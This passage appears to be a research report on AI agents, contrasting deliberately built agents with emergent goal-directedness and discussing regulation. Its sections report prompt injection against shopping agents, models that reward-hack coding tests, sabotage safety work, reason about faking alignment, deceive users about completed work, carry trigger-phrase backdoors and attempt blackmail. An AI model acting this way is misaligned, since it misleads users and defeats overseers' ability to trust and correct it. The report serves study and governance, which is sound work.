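# Deliberately Built AI Agents and Unintended Goal-Directedness: Two Risk Pathways and the Rules That Apply to Them

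## Two ways an AI system can come to pursue goals

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions with little human supervision. Agents write and test software, handle customers' requests and drive taxis. Companies build most agents deliberately, but an AI system can also come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, as a by-product of its training or its interactions with people and other software.

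A *deliberately built agent* is a system that its makers designed to pursue goals over many steps, with tools and limited supervision. *Emergent goal-directedness* is behaviour that steers persistently towards an outcome that no developer, deployer or user specified. The developer trains the model and the deployer puts a system based on it into use, though one firm may do both. Both pathways can lead to the same harm, such as a deleted database, but a court or regulator looking for the human choice behind that harm will find something different in each case.

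### Agents, autonomy and goals in behavioural terms

Computer scientists have long used "agent" for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes even a motion-sensitive light switch. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that people now mostly use the word for systems in which the model chooses which actions to take and in what order. A program that calls a model in a sequence fixed in advance is a workflow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and adapts during uncertain tasks "with little to no human oversight".

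An AI system can pursue goals without being conscious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a robot can cross a room and do complicated work there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control and grade it on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. A system at the lowest level can act only as the person in charge dictates.

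Philosophers disagree about whether agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, think it does, and profile systems on seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner scores low but still counts as an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, prefer a threshold, under which a system is an agent only if what it does always reflects its own history, its repertoire of behaviour and its surroundings. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet it.

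*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) takes an older sense of autonomy from the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In this sense, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A company has less control over this kind of autonomy, which develops through training, than over freedom from supervision, which it can grant by changing a setting.

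Goal-directedness is harder to identify. The usual behavioural test compares a system's actions with the best actions for pursuing a candidate goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put an agent based on the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes and compared each move with the optimal one. The agent became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference, which suggests that its behaviour depended on the target rather than the layout. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

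Nobody had asked for the key, but the pull toward it was mild and the prompt had explained what the key symbol meant, so the result hardly amounts to a hidden purpose. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, because behaviour alone can mislead in two ways. A system may aim at the goal but lack the skill to reach it, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects both methods and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, it will be hard to prove a case under any law that depends on whether a system "had" a goal.

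The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers a workable standard in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A system counts as a planner if it is close enough to being one that we can predict its behavior by treating it as one. The game-playing program AlphaZero meets this standard, but a thermostat does not.

### How a harness makes an agent out of a text predictor

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it does not keep acting on the world, so *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that it is not an agent. It becomes one through a *harness*, the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permissions and calls it repeatedly.

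The harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as running a program. The harness checks that request against the permissions the user has granted, runs the program, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task appears complete. It lets an agent with a statistical task load a dataset, write code, run it, read the output and correct the code. Saved notes allow the agent to continue the work in a later session. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites product documentation that describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

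Much of a harness consists of deliberate, written choices, such as which commands need a person's approval and which folders the agent may change, and a regulator can ask to see them. But according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, so the harness forms part of the agent's effective behaviour. When such an agent misbehaves, an investigator may struggle to tell whether a setting or the training was the cause.

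### Three reasons to expect planning

Carlsmith (2021) gives three reasons to expect AI systems to do *agentic planning*, which he defines as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. He puts the most weight on usefulness. Some tasks, such as translating a sentence or classifying a protein, don't seem to require planning. But selling a product or running an experiment involves predicting what each action would lead to and choosing actions accordingly, so a system that cannot plan can take over only part of the work.

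Developers may also build planners for tasks that do not need them because of the techniques available. The cheapest way to automate a thousand jobs with little data on each may be to train one general planner and adapt it. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which flammable wood is the cheapest material, so makers produce flammable tables although no customer wants them to burn easily.

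The remaining reason is that training a system hard enough to predict text could produce internal planning as a by-product, because planning helps with prediction. The designers might be unable to tell that this had happened.

Carlsmith is cautious, noting that claims that a machine will need some human ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor record. He also describes how a company might automate a chief executive's planning with several systems, one proposing plans, another forecasting earnings and another checking legality, none of which plans by itself. The spread of coding agents since he wrote has supported the argument from usefulness, at least for software. Carlsmith expects planning to be more likely to arise as a by-product the more useful it is, so the same pressure that leads firms to build agents also makes unintended ones more likely.

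### How training can instil a goal nobody chose

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap itself optimises nothing. Many trained networks may be like the cap. Training could also produce *learned optimisation*, in which a network searches through possible plans and picks those that score well on an objective of its own.

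The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. Training adjusts the network according to how its behaviour scores, not according to the objective it uses to select that behaviour, so the network can learn either objective. Suppose the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it learned to reach doors, it goes to a door. If it learned to reach red things, it navigates just as skilfully to a red object, so its skill has carried over to the new maze without the intended goal.

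The maze is a thought experiment, but researchers have seen similar behaviour in a real experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had an unintended goal in the behavioural sense, but the result does not show that its network was searching through plans internally, as Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser. They called the conditions that produce such networks very poorly understood.

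*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes it as exploiting shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its purpose. The score has a loophole, unlike in the maze example, where the reward was sound but the agent learned something else. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but their answers were no more accurate.

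Models differ considerably in how often they do this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates in tasks with tools and found 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. The 0% rates cover only exploits that the benchmark can detect. A single hack does not establish that a model has a goal, but a model that pursued a high score across many unrelated tasks would fit the definition of emergent goal-directedness.

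### Two questions for sorting cases

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment of the system, and systemic effects on society. These categories do not record whether anyone meant the system to act on its own. The scheme below classifies each case by whether someone designed the system's autonomy and whether someone designed the goal it pursued. It was devised for this report and is not an established taxonomy.

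| | Someone designed the goal | Nobody designed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone designed the autonomy** | A driverless taxi: the maker built it to drive unsupervised, and the passenger names the destination | The coin agent: researchers built it to move through a game, and it learned to head for a location |
| **Nobody designed the autonomy** | A text predictor that comes to make and execute plans because this improves its predictions (so far a hypothetical case) | A chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail and hacking, which no one had intended |

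The taxi example comes from Chai and Railton, who observe that people still set most agents' end goals and leave the sub-goals and plans to the system. This creates a borderline class of cases in which a user sets a harmless goal and the agent pursues it by harmful means that nobody designed.

The chatbot described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an early version of a leading product, is the weakest of the four examples. Its few threatening messages were unwanted output, but they don't show that it persistently pursued a goal. An AI system that a person instructs to undermine human control belongs in the same cell as the taxi, because the scheme classifies systems by whether someone designed their autonomy and goal, regardless of whether the design is good.

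### Liability, evaluation and deployment rules

*Liability* rules determine who pays after harm has occurred. Many depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm. Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to prove carelessness or intent. Foreseeability is harder to argue when no one specified the system's goal, and when several agents interact, it may be hard even to identify when and how the failure occurred.

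*Evaluation requirements* specify what must be tested, when, and by whom. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while propensity tests measure what it tends to do. Testers at least know the intended goal of a built agent, but they may have no list of goals to test an emergent one against. Models also now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

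*Deployment rules* govern what a company may release or use, and on what conditions. Some developers have adopted such rules voluntarily. The version of Meta's framework in the same report bars the release of a model at the "high" risk level, and OpenAI's halts further development at the "critical" level until specified safeguards are in place. A rule that applies only from release does not cover internal use, in which a developer runs a model inside the company for research, testing or its own work.

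The thesis under test is that a deliberately built agent has an identifiable design decision to regulate, while an emergent one may not. Someone chose the built agent's tools and permissions, whereas nobody chose "red" over "door". But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to doubt the thesis. It describes *loss of control* (a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system) as requiring sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an environment that gives the system an opportunity to do damage. The propensity may arise without anyone choosing it, but people decide where a system runs and what it can reach. Laboratory evidence of unintended goals and the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face are both relevant to how far regulating these deployment decisions can make up for a missing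 design decision.

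## Personal and workplace agents sold as products

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal AI agents that handle email, shopping and office work. They belong in the same category as the driverless taxi because their makers built them to pursue users' goals with little supervision. They should be the easiest case to regulate, since an identifiable person or company made nearly every decision that affects their safety.

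Meta released Muse in early September 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it called "always-on agents built to handle everything" in *Introducing dots*. At first only Pro subscribers could use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI advertises them for workplace tasks such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

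### The decisions behind Dots and Muse

Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user chooses to connect, as OpenAI explains in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). Using separate machines isolates one user's agent from another's, but it does not limit what an agent can do inside an account its user has connected.

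In workplace versions of ChatGPT, an administrator adds a custom app and each employee must then link an account to it, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*. Administrators who turn on a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode can also choose which actions within an app to allow, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains. A private user makes these choices without an administrator.

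Since 2 December, a dot can also sign in to websites with passwords stored in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. The user approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). With 1Password, the model never receives the password. But one approval can give the dot access to an account for a whole session, including for tasks the user had not considered when approving the login.

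What an agent remembers depends partly on its settings. Xcelcor advises Dots users to check what the agent remembers and whether OpenAI trains its models on the agent's work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised a version of Muse's virtual machine that would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

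OpenAI controls agents' spending by requiring user approval. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a digital wallet that lets an agent pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

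Meta has a commercial interest in larger and more frequent purchases. It offers Muse free to most users and plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps complete a sale. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. A tight spending limit would protect users from expensive mistakes but cost Meta revenue.

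OpenAI lets users write Custom Rules about what a dot may do on its own, and it runs a separate check before a dot acts. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user has bought. The dot looks up the shop's price-match policy on its own but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

Users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background tasks in a new activity view. At work, the employer also decides whether to have the agents at all, but will have to turn them off if it does not want them. OpenAI describes Dots as already "enabled by default" on its Enterprise plan, while Ortiz reports that they will switch on by default on 13 January, after a free trial.

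### Four risks and who could prevent them

OpenAI already knew about most of the risks from an earlier agent that used a web browser. Its *Operator System Card* lists harmful requests from users, hijacking by malicious websites and mistakes that are hard to reverse. The agent's safeguards were refusals, confirmation prompts and monitoring.

Confirmation prompts do little against misuse, because the person who approves the action is the one misusing the agent. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests and watch for suspicious activity. Website owners can also help, but only if they can recognise an agent when it visits.

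In *prompt injection*, an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. This is possible because the harness puts the user's request and that content into the same text, and the model may follow instructions from either. In 2025, security researchers found that malicious pages could make Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carry out hidden commands. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its own protections reduce this risk but do not remove it.

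The model may sometimes follow a planted instruction, and the damage then depends on what the agent can do. Users can restrict which websites a dot may open. The developer decides which actions need approval regardless of the user's settings.

*Excessive permissions* make ordinary software flaws more serious. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malware already on the computer change an undocumented setting and capture the token used to control the agent. Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta removed the setting within a day. It could have left the setting out of the released app, and a user who had not linked a phone would have been less exposed.

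Another outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports that Meta then strengthened its safety warning. A warning leaves the decision to the user, who may know little about the danger. Columbus found that employers' security teams lack a central view of what Muse can access, so employers are not much better placed to judge the danger.

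*Plain error* can cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI warns administrators that a model can make mistakes when it changes data, which could cause data loss. Administrators can prevent some of these mistakes by giving an agent read-only access to records. A confirmation prompt also helps if the person reads it. Fintech News Singapore reported that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. People may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake by an agent that is nearly always right.

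### What developers disclose about testing

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, surveys 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, before Dots and Muse existed. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept products that could pursue high-level goals with little oversight, change things in their environment and handle vague instructions. Each product also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and sufficiently prominent. The 30 agents comprise 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 workplace platforms.

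Seven experts recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded.

| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| No public information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
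| A published safety framework that covers the agent | 15 of 30 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 of 30 |

So only about one in six of the agents had published internal safety results. This figure counts products rather than companies, and OpenAI alone accounts for five of the 30. A missing entry means the researchers found no public results, but the company may have tested its agent without publishing them.

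According to the index's *Further Details* page, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the other nine, developers could cite only tests of the underlying model, if any. Those tests are a poor substitute, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage once a harness gives it tools and passwords.

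Comet had one of the highest autonomy ratings in the index and carried out tasks without stopping for approval, but Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed safety evaluation or third-party testing of it.

Meta and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they designed their new agents for safety. Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) has the stated aim of showing users how much they can trust the agent in practice. Such an account helps a regulator identify who decided what, but the regulator would still need test results to know how often the safeguards fail.

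### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

On 22 January 2026 Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA had developed as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. It has four parts, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists as follows:

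- assessing and bounding the risks upfront;
- making humans meaningfully accountable;
- implementing technical controls and processes;
- enabling end-user responsibility.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It applies whether an organisation builds its own agents or uses someone else's, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. An employer in Singapore therefore cannot avoid responsibility by buying an agent from another company.

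In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop voluntary standards for agents' security, their identity and how they work with other systems. Companies have to follow NIST standards only if a law, regulator or contract requires it.

Identity standards would help websites recognize agents, which is often difficult now. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index published stable identifying details that a website could check, and six imitated ordinary human browsing. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they come from.

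Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, because a website that recognises an agent can refuse it. Some retailers already ban agents, according to Steele, and Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet does not identify itself. OpenAI has taken the opposite approach with Wallet and is giving businesses tools and guidance for customers who use agents.

### An unauthorised purchase

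Suppose a user asks a dot to find a television for under $500. A shop's web page contains hidden instructions for shopping agents to order a $900 model, and the dot follows them. If the dot pays through Wallet, the order stops at the approval screen, where the user can see the item and the total. The purchase goes through only if the user approves it without checking these details.

The dot might also buy without using Wallet. If the user let it sign in to the shop's website that morning and keeps a card on file there, the shop's checkout may not require a fingerprint. The remaining protections would be OpenAI's separate check and any Custom Rule the user has written about spending.

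Singapore's framework would be most useful before any of this happened. To bound the risks upfront, an organisation could let the agent browse shops but require every payment to go through a wallet with its own approval step. For meaningful accountability, a named person would have to approve purchases, with the original $500 limit shown next to the price. The technical controls would include a test with planted instructions on a dummy shop page. The organisation would also need to tell users that a login lasts beyond the task they approved it for.

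Standards for agent identity would help the shop tell that the customer was an agent. The shop could then ask the account holder to confirm any large order. It might also block the agent, which would prevent this purchase along with many legitimate ones.

In this example, a different party controls each safeguard. The user approved the login and stored the card, OpenAI chose how long one approval lasts, and the shop designed its checkout. OpenAI says Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes. When those protections do not apply, who should pay is a question of liability law.

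### Where the assumptions fail

This guidance works best when an agent has a known purpose, a known operator and a fixed set of permissions, but consumer agents already fit all three conditions poorly.

An organisation can assess risks upfront only if it knows roughly what the agent will do. OpenAI advertises Dots for almost any task and says they will find ways to help before the user asks. After setup, Ortiz began receiving a Dot's observations without giving it any further input. OpenAI designed the agent to take the initiative, so this is not emergent goal-directedness. But the user has set only a very general goal and the agent works out the particular tasks, so no tester could list them all in advance.

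The operator can be just as hard to identify. Most agents in the index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model inside another company's software, and a customer may then configure the agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, requires approval for its agents' actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. If such an agent deletes customer records, the model's developer, HubSpot and the customer can each blame a decision that someone else made. The AI Agent Index concludes that no single entity in such a chain is clearly responsible.

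Permissions also tend to grow. A user connects an email account one week and a shop the next, and may never consider what the agent could do with both. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, and it expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. Someone approves each permission, but there may be no one responsible for reviewing them together.

Even a well-defined agent with narrow permissions can run on a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots uses the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

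Stricter permissions would have limited the harm that GPT-6.1 Astra could do, but they would not have stopped it from making false reports. A user who relies on an agent's account of its own work cannot supervise it properly if that account is false. OpenAI protected users by not releasing the model, and it could do so only because it had noticed a tendency that presumably nobody had designed.

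## Experiments in which models acquire goals nobody gave them

A tendency like the one that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain after the fact, because any of many training choices could have caused it. In an experiment, researchers can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect and compare how they behave. Since 2025, such comparisons have shown that training can give a model broad tendencies that nobody intended, though it is less certain that those tendencies amount to goals.

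### From insecure code to hostile answers

*Fine-tuning* gives an already trained model further training on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or harmful to the user. Some were arguments that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

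The comparison models help narrow down the cause. A copy trained on secure code stayed normal. So did a copy trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class, so insecure code alone does not cause the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant is deceiving someone. Betley and colleagues also trained a copy to comply with harmful requests. It complied more readily than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions, so the effect is more than a loss of refusal training.

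In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but did so less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

Other groups soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

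The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which sort of character the model imitates. During its original training, a model learns to write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones. When it is then fine-tuned on examples of hidden sabotage, becoming a bit more like a malicious character is an easy way to fit them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was linked to toxic characters and grew stronger in the misaligned models. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in a normal model, it misbehaved. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore its normal behaviour.

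Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI tested this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training on realistic scenarios meant to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered.

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that narrow training can produce a broad propensity, but weaker evidence that it can produce a goal. Most of the tests consist of one question and one answer, so they do not show whether a model that recommends enslaving humanity would work towards it in later replies.

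### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad training data. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat makes the test program exit early with the code that signals success, so the grader records a pass even though the model's solution doesn't work.

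The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked for help with code for a project on detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Runs in which the model had not learned to cheat showed almost none of this.

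Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

In another comparison, the researchers changed only the instructions, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated at a rate above 99%, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. As in the security-class result, the same act had different effects on the model depending on whether the context made it legitimate. This also suggests that a regulator can examine decisions that contribute to emergent behaviour. Although nobody at Anthropic chose the sabotage, someone did choose the vulnerable tasks and the wording of the prompt, and a developer can keep records of both.

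The model in these runs still had some help, because the documents described which cheats existed. The runs show what happens once a model learns to cheat, but they are weaker evidence of how often models find such cheats unaided.

Unwanted traits can also come from another model. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by a "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated traits of a version of Google's Gemini trained in this way, including confusion about dates and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a test scenario they call highly contrived. Removing the training examples that show a trait often works poorly. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed both traits, while deleting those prompts did not.

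So a blackmail attempt in a test may come from inherited habits rather than a goal the model worked out for itself. Engels and Nanda still do not know which features of the data carry the trait. A developer could truthfully report that it had filtered out every example of blackmail and still have a model that blackmails.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developer wants. The agent that might have learned "red" or "door" posed the same problem.

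Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, where "believes" means only that the model answers and acts as if something were true. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, described an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A language model expanded each side's preference into roughly 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model being tested on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, with prompts that didn't mention either side's preference.

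Let R₁ be the share of solutions with double quotation marks when the grader supposedly prefers them, and R₂ the share when the grader supposedly prefers single ones. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive Δ means the model sides with its grader. Odds show differences more clearly than percentages when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

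The two authorities must conflict for the test to work. In early trials the documents described only one authority, and models used that description to guess what the others wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks the test identified the right authority every time.

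They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved stages, of the reinforcement learning run that gave OpenAI's o3 its abilities. These checkpoints had received no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the bias towards the grader tended to rise as training went on. The results stayed flat or changed comparatively little when neither competing authority was the grader, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anything they read.

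Quotation marks are harmless, but the researchers also ran a test in which the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and had to break that promise to complete the task. The table shows how often it did so, with Δ calculated from those rates.

| Stage of o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
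| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

At the later stage, 87% was close to the rate before the model had seen any documents. At the earlier stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The gap between the percentages is therefore better evidence than the percentages themselves, which are partly a product of the method.

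Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that others had trained to reward-hack.

This is the best evidence so far for an unintended goal, because the behaviour changes with the supposed target across different tasks. If such a model ran as a coding agent, it would combine designed autonomy with an undesigned goal, as the coin agent does. But the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The method also cannot show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

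It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. One attempt on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that the training method automatically produces reward-seeking. Outsiders could test Olmo 3 because its checkpoints are public, while the o3 experiment depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

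### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A theory of when reward-seeking spreads might explain why o3 and Olmo differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework against several training pipelines and models.

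A simpler model in *Physics of RL* makes the mechanism easier to see. In each training environment,

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that the model reasons about what its grader wants, S is the reward it earns when it does so, and L is the reward it earns by relying on skills specific to that environment. While S is larger than L, training raises p. But training also improves the local skills, and once L has caught up with S, reasoning about the grader has no further advantage.

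An invented example shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose that reasoning about the grader scores 0.60 in every environment, while skill specific to an environment starts at 0.50 and improves by 0.01 with each round of practice there until it reaches 0.60. The model starts with a 1% chance of reasoning about the grader. Each round multiplies the odds that it does so by the score for reasoning about the grader divided by the score for local skill, a standard rule for competition between strategies.

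With 100 rounds in a single environment, local skill catches up after ten rounds. By then the odds have grown by a factor of about 2.65, and the chance settles at 2.6%. If the same 100 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, local skill has to catch up separately in each, so the odds are multiplied by that factor ten times and the chance ends above 99%.

The result depends on the extreme assumption that reasoning about the grader carries over perfectly from one environment to the next while local skills do not carry over at all. If local skills carried over perfectly, the ten environments would behave like one and the chance would again end at 2.6%. Developers would therefore need to measure *transfer*, the degree to which learning in one environment helps in another. *Physics of RL* also finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before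 it takes over. And a model can earn high rewards without representing the idea of reward. In the limiting case, it could memorise a good action for every situation in training.

The o3 results fit this account but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary the number of environments. If the prediction holds, regulators will face a difficulty, because a rule against varied training would effectively ban general-purpose agents. Developers train on many kinds of task to make a model useful for more work.

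### Measures of goal-directedness

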